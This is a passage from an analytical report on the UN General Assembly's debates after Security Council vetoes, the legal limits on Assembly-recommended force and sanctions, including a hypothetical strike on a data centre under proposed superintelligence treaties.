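Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, a participating state could trigger a "snapback" to restore earlier UN sanctions without a new Council vote. France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered it in 2025. China's delegate told the Assembly that the snapback was legally and procedurally flawed (China Daily, *China explains veto on Iran sanctions panel at UN General Assembly*, 2026). China and Russia maintain that the resolution behind the deal expired in October 2025, so the old sanctions never came back and there is nothing for experts to monitor.

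Khalilur Rahman, who had succeeded Baerbock as the Assembly's president, said at the start of the debate that the initiative could not replace effective action by the Council, according to Global Issues. The European Union's delegate argued that the Council was still needed and that no state should stop it from functioning properly. The Chinese delegate said that his country used the veto with great caution and would not give up positions it regarded as matters of principle. The debate brought the two sides no closer. Rahman was to send the Council a summary afterward.

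### Western Sahara

Russia's veto of 30 October had more immediate consequences. It blocked an American draft that would have ended the UN peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara in April 2027 and replaced it with a political mission that no longer prepared for a referendum on the territory's future. Lederer reported that the draft also described autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty as the only feasible solution.

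Legally, only Russia used its veto, although Western Sahara Resource Watch's *US and Russia veto competing Western Sahara resolutions, leaving MINURSO's future uncertain* describes both states as having done so. The vote count in Xinhua's *Security Council fails to renew mandate of UN mission for Western Sahara* (2026) shows that Russia's rival draft would have failed even with American support. The American vote against it was therefore not a veto, and would not by itself have required the General Assembly to meet.

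The mission's mandate had expired ten days before the debate opened on 10 November. Russia's delegate said the American draft sidelined the Polisario Front, the movement seeking independence for the territory, and treated an unfinished decolonisation as Morocco's internal affair. The American delegate defended autonomy as a practical solution. Latvia, which had voted for the draft, said its vote did not mean it recognised Moroccan sovereignty or automatically supported the autonomy plan, according to García (2026), in *La Asamblea General de la ONU deja al descubierto las diferencias*, published on a website sympathetic to the Sahrawi cause.

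Latvia's statement in the debate shows that at least one of the 11 members that voted for the draft did not accept its main political point. Without the debate, other governments might have concluded from the result, 11 votes in favour and a Russian veto, that only Russia stood in the way of a broad agreement.

Fourteen more delegations spoke on 11 November, and the presidency then adjourned the debate without setting a date for the remaining speakers (No te olvides del Sahara Occidental, *La Asamblea General deja sin concluir el debate sobre el veto ruso*, 2026). The debate resumed on 23 November, when Spain regretted the veto and called for gradual limits on the use of vetoes (García, *Intervención completa de España ante la Asamblea General de la ONU*, 2026). No Assembly resolution to replace or revive the mission is known to have followed. Gaston argued on 17 November that the Assembly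 could use its own powers to preserve some of the mission's functions, but by then the UN was already winding the mission up.

### Whether the initiative restrains vetoes

Vetoes have become more frequent since April 2022, although one would expect fewer if the prospect of a public debate discouraged them. Sweden's delegate, speaking for the five Nordic countries when the Assembly adopted the resolution, said that the veto had blocked the Council 17 times in the previous five years, or 3.4 times a year. By October 2025 delegations counted 20 vetoes since the resolution, and permanent members vetoed three more drafts in 2026, for a total of 23 in about four years and seven months, or five a year. That total includes three vetoed amendments, without which the rate is a little over four a year.

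This comparison is very weak evidence about the initiative's effect. The number of vetoes depends on how many contested drafts come to a vote, and the period after April 2022 included the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. Permanent members might have cast even more vetoes without the initiative. The initiative may also have encouraged sponsors to put drafts to a vote even when they expect a veto, because a veto now leads to a debate in the Assembly. In that case the initiative would increase the number of vetoes without making any permanent member more willing to use one.

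Permanent members vetoed seven drafts in 2024, four drafts or amendments in 2025 and three drafts in 2026 up to the end of November. The decline is weak evidence of restraint, because sponsors held back drafts in 2026 that they expected to be vetoed. A case in which a permanent member planned to vote no but abstained to avoid defending its vote in the Assembly would be better evidence, but none is publicly known.

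The July 2022 compromise on aid to Syria is weak evidence that the veto initiative works. Russia vetoed a draft on aid deliveries into the country, and the Council then agreed on a compromise that kept them going. At the veto debate on 21 July, Denmark's delegate credited the united voice of the Council's elected members. The Council had already reached its agreement by then, so the debate cannot have produced it. At most, one could argue that Russia compromised because it knew the debate was coming.

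The debates have rarely led to Assembly resolutions either. Only one of the 16 debates, counting those of 2026, seems to have been followed soon afterwards by a resolution on the same question. The Assembly finished debating the American veto on Palestinian membership on 6 May 2024, and four days later it gave Palestine additional rights in the Assembly. But it did so in the tenth emergency special session, using a procedure that predated the veto initiative.

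This record makes the initiative look weaker than it is. When members have a draft ready and enough votes to pass it, they can go straight to an emergency special session, and the exception then removes the need for a veto debate. The vetoes that are debated under the initiative tend to be those for which members had no agreed text to begin with. The low number of resolutions therefore reflects this selection as well as the lack of follow-up.

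### What publicity is worth

The main argument for the initiative is that it makes permanent members answer to the states on whose behalf the Council acts. At the first debate, in June 2022, Costa Rica's delegate said that it ended the Council's monologue towards the Assembly. Since then, governments with no seat on the Council have been able to respond to each veto on the record. The Council's ten elected members have also used the debates to speak together, and made their first joint statement in the Assembly in March 2024, after the United States vetoed a call for a humanitarian ceasefire in Gaza.

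Russia's delegate objected in 2022 that permanent members already explain their vetoes in the Council and that repeating the explanation would add nothing. The Hormuz debate gives this objection some support, since Russia referred members back to the detailed statement it had made on the day of the vote. The Assembly mainly adds other states' responses, including replies from states that could not vote in the Council and clarifications such as Latvia's.

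Russia also disputes that a veto is a failure that needs explaining. It describes the veto as a right that forces Council members to compromise, and says many vetoes happen because sponsors would rather embarrass an opponent than agree on a text. Sponsors do sometimes call votes they expect to lose. But the Hormuz negotiations fit Russia's account poorly, because the sponsors made repeated concessions and still met two vetoes. Brazil made a stronger case for the veto in 2022, when its delegate called it a safeguard against the use of force. China and Russia made much the same argument over Hormuz.

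Critics who want the Assembly to do more have the opposite complaint, that states make speeches and then move on. Successive presidents of the Assembly have said something similar. In March 2025, Philémon Yang asked members to consider how to make their deliberations more binding, according to Global Issues' *UN Assembly President calls for just and lasting peace in Ukraine* (2025). The Assembly has no legal power to do that, but it could do more to turn debates into recommendations.

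### Proposals for follow-up

In a 2024 publication of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Oona Hathaway and Stewart Patrick proposed giving the Assembly a mechanism, perhaps a standing working group, to help it adopt a resolution whenever a veto leads to a debate. According to Security Council Report, the group could weigh the political benefits and drawbacks of a resolution, advise the drafters and gather support. The organization cautions that individual states already do this work when they want a resolution, and that a permanent group might only add another layer of bureaucracy.

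Of the 2026 cases, a working group would have helped more with Western Sahara than with Hormuz. The sponsors on Hormuz had plenty of diplomatic capacity, but the membership was divided on what a resolution should do, and a working group could not have removed that disagreement. On Western Sahara, everyone knew months in advance that the mission's mandate would end on 31 October, but the 10-day timetable was too slow to prevent a gap. A group that prepared a draft before the Council voted could have saved the Assembly time, provided enough states wanted the mission to continue.

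The Assembly itself took a smaller step in Resolution 79/327 of 5 September 2025, a broad text on improving its own work. It asked its President to keep preparing detailed summaries of veto debates, "including recommendations for action based on such discussions". Mexico and a group of 27 states that campaigns for a more accountable Council apparently pushed for this clause. Such recommendations could give members a definite proposal to accept or reject while the veto is still recent.

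The first summary under the new instruction, on the Gaza debate of 1 October 2025, was disappointing because it quoted the request for recommendations but only listed what delegations had said. Baerbock's April 2026 call for draft resolutions was more direct, but she made it in her opening remarks, before the discussion on which the President is supposed to base recommendations.

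## What the Assembly may not do: binding orders, coercion and armed force

When states take a matter to the General Assembly after a veto, the Charter lets the Assembly recommend almost any measure but order very few. Some acts remain unlawful even if the Assembly recommends them. Much of the argument about these limits is over what "action" means in Article 11(2), which requires the Assembly to leave such action to the Council.

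If "action" means coercing a state under Chapter VII, the Assembly may recommend ways of keeping the peace but may not coerce anyone. The meaning of "action" was unsettled until 1962. Lawyers still disagree about whether the Assembly may recommend that states use coercion themselves.

### The dispute over "action"

Soviet delegates opposed the American plan in 1950 by arguing that, under Article 11(2), the Assembly could discuss a threat to the peace but had to refer any case that needed practical measures to the Council and leave it there. The plan's supporters replied that Articles 10, 11 and 14 let the Assembly recommend measures on any matter within the Charter. According to the UN General Assembly's record of the committee debate, they also argued that Article 12 restricted the Assembly only while the Council was doing its job.

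The American position had changed since the San Francisco conference. In his official report on the conference in 1945, the Secretary of State had listed the different functions of the Assembly and the Council as an advantage of the Charter, since their counterparts in the League of Nations had not been separated in this way.

Hans Kelsen, an Austrian-born jurist who had just published a long commentary on the Charter, had doubts about the plan. He thought the UN's recent steps might well be unconstitutional under the 1945 text, but might also be seen as the beginning of a new law of the United Nations. An old legal maxim holds that no law can arise from a wrong, and Kelsen remarked drily that the opposite might apply here. Whether the law would change in this way depended on what states did next. They went on to accept peacekeeping forces created by the Assembly, but they have done very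 little to establish an Assembly power to recommend war.

### The Certain Expenses case

The question reached the International Court of Justice through a dispute over who had to pay for two UN forces. The Assembly had created one for Egypt in 1956. The Council had sent the other to the Congo in 1960, and the Assembly later supported it. The Assembly divided the costs among all members, including $48.5 million for the Congo in 1960 and $100 million for the first ten months of 1961. The Soviet Union and its allies refused to pay for either force, and France refused to pay for the Congo force. In December 1961 the Assembly asked the Court whether these costs were "expenses of the Organization", which Article 17(2) obliges members to pay.

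The objectors argued that only the Council could decide on action to keep the peace. In their view, the Assembly could only make recommendations, so it could not oblige states to pay for carrying them out. They also argued that the Charter left the cost of such operations to the troop agreements foreseen in Article 43, none of which existed.

In *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962), the International Court of Justice rejected both arguments by nine votes to five. It read "action" in Article 11(2) as coercive or enforcement action of the kind described in Chapter VII, because a broader meaning would clash with the rest of the paragraph, which lets the Assembly make recommendations on specific cases that states bring to it. The Court found that neither operation was enforcement action, because Egypt had consented to the force on its territory and the troops in the Congo had no authority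 to take military action against any state. The Assembly could therefore organise peacekeeping with the consent of the states concerned and charge the members for it.

The dissenters were the Court's Polish president, Bohdan Winiarski, and the judges from Argentina, France, Peru and the Soviet Union. Even within the majority, Jean Spiropoulos of Greece agreed that members had to pay but declined to say whether the two operations conformed to the Charter. The Court's conclusion did not strictly depend on its reading of "action", because the judges reasoned that if the wrong UN body had started an operation, this would be an internal irregularity and the costs could still be expenses of the UN.

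The Court's reading has nevertheless become standard. It did not end the dispute, because advisory opinions are not binding. The Assembly accepted the opinion in December 1962, but the Soviet Union and France still did not pay.

### Whether recommending coercion is itself "action"

Both operations rested on consent, so the Court did not have to decide whether the Assembly may recommend measures against a state's will. Its wording supports either answer. The judges wrote that only the Council can "require" coercive enforcement against an aggressor, which would leave the Assembly free to recommend it. They also reasoned that "action" could not include recommendations, since the Council and the Assembly can both make those. But in discussing the force in Egypt, they wrote that enforcement action "could be authorized only by the Security Council", and recommending that states attack another country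 looks very much like authorising them to do so.

Whether the Assembly can give permission matters most for measures that would otherwise be illegal. A government can usually stop buying another country's oil without permission, unless it has promised by treaty to keep buying, so an Assembly resolution recommending an oil boycott does not intrude on the Council's powers. Bombing another country, however, violates the basic rule against using force unless a legal exception applies. An Assembly recommendation to bomb would help a government legally only if it also gave permission, and Article 11(2) seems to reserve that permission for the Council.

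The most workable reading is that the Assembly may recommend any measure that states could lawfully take on their own. This reading fits its practice since 1946, when it asked members to recall their ambassadors from Spain. Johnson's view is similar. He accepts recommended sanctions but thinks the Assembly should avoid authorising coercive force.

Article 14 does little to change these limits. The Court noted that the Assembly might have relied on it for the force in Egypt, because it allows the Assembly to recommend "measures" and is subject only to Article 12. But those measures are for "peaceful adjustment", which can hardly include an attack.

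### The ban on force and its exceptions

Article 2(4) forbids states to threaten or use force against another state's "territorial integrity or political independence", or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. The Charter's main exceptions are force that the Council authorises under Chapter VII and self-defence, which Article 51 preserves "if an armed attack occurs".

A state under attack may defend itself and ask other states to help, and none of them needs approval from any UN body. This right lasts until the Council has taken the measures necessary to restore peace. States must report their actions to the Council and may use only necessary and proportionate force.

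The Charter contains no similar exception for force that the Assembly recommends. The sponsors of Resolution 377 still expected the Assembly to have some military role, though whether it had such a power depends on the Charter. The Assembly asked members to keep national units ready to serve "upon recommendation by the Security Council or the General Assembly".

### Korea and Resolution 498

Resolution 498 of 1 February 1951 is the only resolution under this procedure in which the Assembly arguably recommended that states fight. The Assembly found that the People's Republic of China had engaged in aggression in Korea and called on all states to "lend every assistance to the United Nations action in Korea". The text did not mention armed force, but the UN action was a war, so "every assistance" could naturally be read to include troops.

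There are three main ways to read this resolution:

- **A new recommendation of force.** The Assembly used the power it had claimed three months earlier. It repeated Resolution 377's wording and found an act of aggression, which is enough under that resolution for a recommendation of force.
- **Support for self-defence.** North Korea had attacked the South, so other states could fight on the South's side under Article 51. The Assembly only encouraged them to do what they already had a right to do. Johnson prefers this reading.
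- **Support for an operation the Council had started.** The Council's recommendation of June 1950 still stood, because later Soviet vetoes could block new resolutions but could not cancel it.

The last two readings overlap because lawyers have never agreed on how to classify the Council's action in June 1950. It asked states to help "repel the armed attack", which sounds like self-defence, but also to restore peace and security in the area, which sounds like enforcement.

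Self-defence justifies the defence of South Korea well, but it justifies the advance deep into the North in the autumn of 1950 less well. The Assembly had encouraged that advance on 7 October by recommending steps to ensure stability throughout Korea. The Council's broader wording covers it better.

Resolution 498 can be read as creating new authority, but on that reading it is a weak precedent. The troops had already been fighting in Korea for seven months and did not need the resolution to justify their presence, so it gives little help to states that want the Assembly to start a military operation that does not yet have a legal basis. The Assembly also was not acting against a sitting permanent member, because the government on Taiwan still held China's seat.

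Another candidate is the Assembly's September 1981 resolution on Namibia, which South Africa was occupying. The Assembly asked states to give military assistance to SWAPO, the Namibian liberation movement, and to the neighbouring countries South Africa was attacking. Johnson treats this too as support for self-defence, which is convincing for the neighbouring countries but less so for SWAPO, which was not a state. Even so, the Assembly was asking governments to help others who were already fighting, not to attack South Africa themselves.

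### Whether an Assembly vote can make force lawful

Johnson argues against such a power on the ground that the Assembly cannot release states from Article 2(4), and never could. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, listed consent, self-defence, countermeasures, *force majeure*, distress and necessity as the six circumstances that can excuse an otherwise unlawful act. An Assembly vote is not among them. The commission added that none of these can excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states cannot contract out of it. Lawyers widely regard the ban on aggressive force as such a norm.

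Johnson illustrates the difference with Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. If a permanent member had vetoed the Council's authorisation of force, the Assembly could still have urged states to help defend Kuwait, because Iraq had attacked it. But if a government were murdering part of its own population and had not attacked another state, states that invaded to stop the killing would risk violating Article 2(4), even if the Assembly had recommended the invasion.

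Other lawyers think the Assembly can do more. Khalil (2018), in *Overcoming the Veto to Save Lives*, agrees that states may not intervene on their own authority to stop atrocities. But she argues that a recommendation under Resolution 377 would "internationalize and legalize" their use of force. She points out that the Council's responsibility is only "primary", and cites the military language in Resolution 377 and the Assembly's later practice. In her view, mass atrocities should count as a breach of the peace even within one country.

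The practice she cites gives the argument only limited support. It consists of calls for troops to withdraw, arms embargoes, a force that Egypt accepted and the appeal for military aid over Namibia. The Assembly could do almost all of this without a power to make unlawful force lawful.

André de Hoogh, another international lawyer, raised a further objection in a comment on Khalil's article. To his knowledge, the Council had always treated atrocities within one country as threats to the peace. It had found breaches of the peace only in Korea, the Falklands, the Iran–Iraq war and Kuwait, which were all conflicts between states or between the two Koreas. Resolution 377 does not provide for force against mere threats. Khalil replied that by endorsing a responsibility to protect civilians, the Assembly had already warned governments that atrocities against their own people would be seen as a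 breach of the peace. His reply is an argument for changing how states use the term, which they have not yet done.

Kirgis (2014), in *He Got It Almost Right*, makes a more careful case in reply to Johnson. He observes that Article 2(4) could be read as banning only force that aims to change borders or otherwise conflicts with the UN's purposes, which include solving humanitarian problems. A rescue operation might therefore fall outside the ban, especially if two-thirds of the Assembly had approved it. He also concludes that the Assembly could recommend force beyond self-defence, because the Council may do so and the Wall opinion recognised the Assembly's own role in keeping the peace.

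Both parts of the argument have problems. Delegates at San Francisco added the words about territorial integrity to reassure smaller states, so it would be odd to read them as permission to send troops into a country without its consent. In 1949 the Court also rejected Britain's argument that sweeping mines in Albanian waters against Albania's wishes was justified partly because it did not threaten Albania's territorial integrity. The Wall opinion concerned the Assembly's power to deal with a subject in parallel with the Council and to ask for legal advice. If it also gave the Assembly the power to permit war, it would leave very little of the Court's own reading of Article 11(2).

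The better evidence that the Assembly has a military power comes from 1950. Johnson cites the legal scholar Thomas Franck, who found that states on both sides of the debate expected Resolution 377 to let the Assembly deploy military force in some cases. But the Assembly cannot amend the Charter by resolution, so such a power would need support from states' later practice, which mostly counts against it. NATO did not seek the Assembly's approval before bombing Yugoslavia in 1999. In 2005 world leaders accepted a responsibility to protect populations from genocide and other mass crimes, but said they would act collectively through the Council.

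Between those two events, an international commission set up by Canada suggested that overwhelming support in the Assembly would give an intervention "a high degree of legitimacy". Calling an intervention legitimate is a weaker claim than calling it lawful, and neither the Secretary-General nor the UN's own panel of experts endorsed the commission's suggestion.

Another way around deadlock is to challenge the veto itself. *The Role of the UN Security Council & General Assembly* argues that a veto raises questions of legality when a state uses it to help maintain a serious breach of a peremptory norm, such as a war of aggression. Even on that view, the Assembly does not gain the Council's powers and, according to the article, can never fully replace a deadlocked Council.

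Johnson has the stronger argument. Even on his view, when states disagree about whether there has been an armed attack, a finding by a large Assembly majority that one country has attacked another would help states assisting the victim to show that they are acting lawfully, though it would not create a right of self-defence.

### The calls for a force in Gaza

In 2025 several groups asked the Assembly to test these limits. On 10 August Riyad Mansour, the Palestinian representative at the UN, told the Council that Palestinians needed an immediate international protection force. Two days later DAWN, a human rights organisation in Washington, urged the Assembly to deploy one through Uniting for Peace (*UN General Assembly*, 2025). Middle East Eye reported that the Gaza Tribunal, an unofficial civil society initiative, wanted the Assembly to authorise an armed multinational force. On 5 September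 a group of UN human rights experts asked the Assembly to recommend a peace operation, among other measures.

Just Security's *From Peacekeepers to Naval Convoys*, an analysis published on 18 September, found that the Assembly had the power to create a peace operation for Gaza, even an armed one, with or without Resolution 377. In either case, the force would need consent to enter, which Israel was very unlikely to give.

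The International Court of Justice held in July 2024 that Israel's occupation did not entitle it to sovereignty over any part of the Occupied Palestinian Territory, so one can argue that Palestinian authorities, not Israel, should decide who may enter Gaza. Just Security treats this argument as serious but not settled. Palestinian consent could allow a force to be in Gaza, but it would not by itself allow that force to fight the Israeli army to get there.

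The same analysis discusses the legal scholar Rebecca Barber's proposal for delivering aid without consent. The Assembly would find that the need was overwhelming and that no alternative remained, and states could then rely on necessity to excuse the unauthorised deliveries. This might work for unarmed aid, but not for an armed operation that violated Article 2(4), because necessity cannot excuse the breach of a peremptory norm.

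In *Uniting for Peace in Gaza*, Istrefi (2025) strongly supports Assembly action and considers all six of the UN experts' proposals compatible with the Charter, but accepts a similar limit on its powers. In Istrefi's view, the Assembly could only recommend aid convoys, not "authorize" them as the Council can under Chapter VII.

The Assembly did not create a force. After a ceasefire in October, the Council authorised an international stabilisation force for Gaza on 17 November 2025, with China and Russia abstaining. The episode produced useful legal arguments, but it remains unknown what would have happened if the Assembly had sent troops without Israel's agreement.

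### A strike on a data centre

Some proposed treaties against artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every cognitive task, would allow a much more drastic use of force. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. The draft would ban training AI systems with more than 10²⁴ computing operations.

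Article XII of the draft permits "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, the seizure of AI chips and "military actions to disable or destroy AI hardware". A party could take such action against any state, including one outside the treaty. The party would need credible evidence that the state was violating the treaty's limits, or was about to, in order to develop or deploy superintelligence. The action would have to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, other steps would come first, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council.

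Under the draft treaty, a state would not need approval from the Security Council or the General Assembly to act. The treaty's own executive council would review each action, but the state would not have to wait for its permission. The Assembly is mentioned only in the commentary on disputes, which suggests that the executive council could send its recommendations to both UN bodies, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

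*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book on superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contains an almost identical article. Its drafters say they are not well-versed in international law. Its definitions also make a strike easier to justify, because they count any unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. A training run only slightly over the limit could therefore be enough to justify one.

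Suppose a permanent member has joined such a treaty, and other states discover that it is conducting a forbidden training run in a data centre on its own territory. The member vetoes every draft resolution in the Council, and the Assembly then recommends, by a two-thirds majority, that states destroy the data centre. No government is known to have proposed such a vote.

Both drafts invoke self-defence under Article 51 and assert that the scale and speed of the danger may require states to act before superintelligence exists. But Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not one. Many governments accept that a state may strike first when an attack is imminent, but a training run falls well short of an imminent attack. Its owner may have no plan to attack anyone, and the feared harm may come from losing control of the system.

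In the closest precedent, the Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 bombing of a nuclear reactor in Iraq as a violation of the Charter, although Israel said the reactor would produce weapons. Scher and colleagues cite other precedents, including the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. These show that states sometimes use force to stop a dangerous technology, but they do not establish that the law allows it.

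An Assembly vote would not supply the missing legal authority to use force. If the permanent member used its AI system to cripple another country's hospitals and power stations, the victim might well have a right to strike back even without a vote. If there had been no armed attack and none was imminent, the Assembly could not create that right by declaring that an attack had occurred.

Treaty consent is a better argument. A government that invites foreign aircraft to bomb a site on its territory is not the victim of unlawful force. If the data centre stood in a smaller country whose government asked for help destroying it, Article 2(4) would not be an obstacle. By joining the treaty, the permanent member would have accepted Article XII, in which the parties agree not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression.

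The state would, however, have consented years earlier and would now be objecting. If advance consent were enough, states could license future wars against one another by treaty. Many lawyers therefore require consent at the time of the operation. A treaty that permitted force against an unwilling state might also be void for conflicting with a peremptory norm. Under Article 103 of the Charter, Charter duties prevail over those in other treaties.

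Defenders of advance consent can point to the African Union's founding treaty, which gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state in cases such as genocide. The Union has never used this right to send troops against a government's will, so the treaty shows that states will sign such a clause but not that it would work in practice.

The drafts' wording leaves further doubt about consent. They authorise action against parties in general terms, but no party expressly agrees to military strikes on its own territory. They also keep a state subject to Protective Actions after it withdraws from the treaty. A state could perhaps agree to that when it joined, but the clause cannot establish the consent of a state that never joined.

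The Assembly's vote would matter to this argument only if the treaty gave it a role. *Uniting for Peace Resolution of the United Nations* describes an old model for this, a 1949 proposal in the US Senate for a treaty based on Article 51. If the Council could not act, the parties would use force against an aggressor when two-thirds of the Assembly, including three of the five great powers, called for it. States never concluded such a treaty. An AI agreement could contain a similar clause, but the legal authority would come from the states' consent, with all the doubts that involves, and not from the Assembly.

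Resolution 377 does not help either, because a forbidden training run is hard to describe as a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. In 1974 the Assembly defined aggression as the use of armed force by one state against another. The drafts call the development of superintelligence "a threat to global security", and threats are the one category for which Resolution 377 does not mention force. As de Hoogh pointed out, the Assembly could change its resolution to include threats, but that would not give it powers the Charter withholds.

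An Assembly vote therefore could not make the strike lawful. The vote might persuade some governments to excuse the strike afterwards, but the states that carried it out would still have bombed a nuclear-armed country without a sound legal basis. That country could claim a right of self-defence against them under Article 51.

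## Recommended sanctions and the legal cover they give

Refusing to trade with another country is usually lawful, so the Assembly can recommend sanctions much more easily than armed force. The closest precedent for an embargo on a technology is Resolution 500 of 18 May 1951, in which the Assembly asked every state to stop sending arms and strategic materials to areas controlled by the People's Republic of China and the North Korean authorities.

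### The embargo of 1951

When the Assembly found in February 1951 that the People's Republic of China had engaged in aggression in Korea, it also asked for a committee to study further measures. This Additional Measures Committee had the same members as the Collective Measures Committee, except that Burma and Yugoslavia did not take part. It took up economic measures first and on 14 May approved an American draft resolution recommending an embargo. Four days later the Assembly adopted an amended version by 47 votes to none, with 8 abstentions. The Soviet Union and four of its allies refused to vote, arguing that only the Council could impose an embargo, according to *Political and Security Questions*, a chapter of the United Nations yearbook for 1951.

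The embargo covered arms, ammunition and implements of war, atomic energy materials, petroleum, transport materials of strategic value, and "items useful in the production of arms". The last category was the vaguest and comes closest to a modern technology control. Each state decided for itself which of its exports fell under the embargo. The Assembly also asked states to stop traders from getting around other countries' controls, and to report to the committee within 30 days.

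American officials wanted the vague wording. In *Position Paper on Economic Measures Against Communist China*, a State Department document of April 1951, Popper warned that arguing over specific goods in a large forum would cause long delays. A general formula would let reluctant governments read it narrowly while giving some UN approval to the total embargo the United States already had in place. According to the State Department's *Additional Measures Committee (AMC)*, Britain would accept only a selective embargo on strategic materials.

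The government in Beijing could not vote on these measures because the government on Taiwan, which voted for the embargo, still held China's seat. Beijing had already called the February resolution null and void, partly because the Assembly had adopted it without China's lawful representatives. The 1951 embargo is therefore a precedent for sanctions against a great power, but not against a sitting permanent member of the Council.

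By December 1951, 37 of the 60 UN members had reported taking action, according to the yearbook. They included Indonesia and Sweden, which had abstained. The list seems incomplete, since it leaves out Iceland, which told the United Nations (1951) that it would cooperate but had no trade with China or North Korea to stop. *The role of the United Nations General Assembly in advancing accountability* (Ramsden, 2021) repeats a 1954 estimate that about 45 countries complied. That figure is plausible if it includes states outside the UN, such as Italy, Spain and West Germany, which reported similar controls.

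### How much the resolution added

Many of these governments had restricted the trade long before the vote. The United States had cut off all exports to mainland China in December 1950. Canada and the main trading countries of Western Europe had been withholding petroleum, munitions and an agreed list of strategic goods since the previous summer. They coordinated these restrictions through the Consultative Group and its committee COCOM, which the United States and its allies used to control exports to Communist countries. Australia told the United Nations that it had for some time banned exports of the listed goods to mainland China. India's delegate gave the existing restrictions as one reason for abstaining, since recommending an embargo already in force could not reduce China's supplies any further.

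Popper's paper largely accepts this point. It found that the allied controls had so far done little to pressure Beijing or weaken its armies in Korea, and suggested that the main value of UN sanctions might be to give condemnation a concrete form. Sanctions also had a more practical benefit for governments that preferred to act quietly. Allen records in *Work of Additional Measures Committee* that American officials told the French ambassador a UN resolution would let France publicise controls it was already applying through COCOM.

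The resolution probably had some effect of its own. Colombia reported to the United Nations that it had issued a decree in June 1951 banning strategic exports to the two countries because it had voted for Resolution 500. Britain banned rubber shipments to China in the week before the Assembly voted. The Spectator's *Pressure on China* (1951) complained that the ban should have come before a recent surge in that trade. The approaching vote may have hastened the ban, but so may American pressure, and their effects are hard to separate.

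In the CIA's *Dear Mr. Moline* (1951), a July letter to the State Department, an official wrote that governments' compliance reports were not comparable because the resolution had not prescribed a form for them. Governments also understood the list of goods differently. No important trading country had an embargo as broad as the American one. Western suppliers were still shipping milling machines, ball bearings and steam turbines, which they did not consider strategic. The official thought this weakened the embargo, because China did not necessarily need the most advanced technology to industrialise.

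As controls tightened in Hong Kong, traders also found new routes through Karachi, Bombay, Calcutta, Singapore, Manila and Macao. India and Pakistan told the UN that they did not export any of the listed articles to China, but the CIA pointed out that they produced nearly all the world's jute, which armies used for sandbags and camouflage.

The Collective Measures Committee later tried to keep states from losing time in a crisis by arguing over which goods an embargo should cover. Its second report listed weapons and strategic goods from which the Council or the Assembly could choose (United Nations). A modern technology embargo would need similar lists and someone to keep them up to date.

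### Later recommendations

The Assembly has since recommended sanctions in very different circumstances:

| Target | What the Assembly asked of states | Vote (for, against, abstaining) | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China and North Korea, May 1951 | An embargo on arms, oil and strategic materials | 47–0–8 | Wide compliance, much of it under existing controls |
| South Africa over apartheid, November 1962 | Break diplomatic relations, close ports and stop trade | 67–16–23 | Main Western partners kept trading |
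| South Africa over Namibia, September 1981 | Cease all dealings with South Africa | 117–0–25 | Main Western partners kept trading |
| Myanmar, June 2021 | "Prevent the flow of arms into Myanmar" | 119–1–36 | Large arms supplies continued |
| Israel over the occupied Palestinian territory, September 2024 | Move towards ending settlement imports and some arms transfers; sanction people who help maintain the occupation | 124–14–43 | A few states acted; the United States kept supplying arms |

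The number of votes in favour is a poor guide to compliance. States with no trade to lose can easily vote yes, while the main suppliers can abstain or vote no. Russia and China abstained on the Myanmar resolution. In May 2023 Tom Andrews, the UN's special rapporteur on the country, reported that its military had imported at least $1 billion of weapons and related goods since the 2021 coup, most of it from suppliers in Russia, China and Singapore. Singapore had voted for the resolution, but that did not stop the trade.

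Slovenia banned imports from Israeli settlements in the occupied Palestinian territory in August 2025, and Spain adopted a similar ban and an arms embargo the following month. Both had voted for the 2024 resolution, but they acted almost a year later, under heavy domestic pressure over the war in Gaza, so it is difficult to say how much the Assembly contributed. The resolution also followed a July 2024 opinion in which the International Court of Justice said that states must not help to maintain the unlawful occupation. To that extent, the Assembly was asking states to carry out a duty they already had.

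Other recommendations also failed to win over the states that mattered most. In 1965 the Assembly asked states to boycott trade with Portugal over its African colonies, and NATO members to stop giving it military help, but arms still reached Portugal. After Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, the Assembly asked states to stop supplying Israel with arms that would enable further aggression. In 1982, after Israel had annexed the Golan Heights, the Assembly asked states to break off all relations with Israel. The United States, Israel's main supplier, voted against both resolutions. According to the United Nations University's *Sanctions and Sanctioning Measures* (2024), the Assembly has recommended sanctions much less often since 1980, and usually only after other measures have failed.

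### Why South Africa's trading partners could refuse

Britain, South Africa's largest trading partner in 1962, voted against the Assembly's resolution, as did France and the United States. None of the three broke a legal duty by continuing to trade, and none had made a political promise to comply. The first governments to cut ties were mostly African and Asian, and they had far less trade to lose. A boycott without Britain could not deprive South Africa of its most important market.

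The Assembly could ask the Council to make sanctions mandatory, and sometimes this worked. In August 1963 the Council called on all states to stop selling arms to South Africa, citing the Assembly's resolution as a reflection of world opinion. It made the arms embargo binding 14 years later. It never imposed a binding ban on general trade with South Africa, and in April 1981 France, the United Kingdom and the United States vetoed four draft resolutions on mandatory sanctions over Namibia.

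The Western position changed substantially only in the mid-1980s. The US Congress passed broad sanctions in 1986 over President Reagan's veto, after years of campaigning by churches, students and civil rights groups. The United Nations University believes the Assembly's persistent attention played an important part in spurring the global response to apartheid. That attention probably helped campaigners, but the sanctions that hurt South Africa most came 24 years after the Assembly first asked for them. South Africa also had no veto to block a binding embargo.

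### When a state needs no excuse

Suppose the Assembly recommends that states stop selling advanced machine tools to another country. A government that has never promised to sell them can lawfully stop. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that a state "is not bound to continue particular trade relations longer than it sees fit" unless a treaty or another specific obligation requires it. Lawyers call an unfriendly but lawful act of this kind retorsion. The Assembly's recommendation may give the government a political reason to stop selling, but the government already had the legal right to do so.

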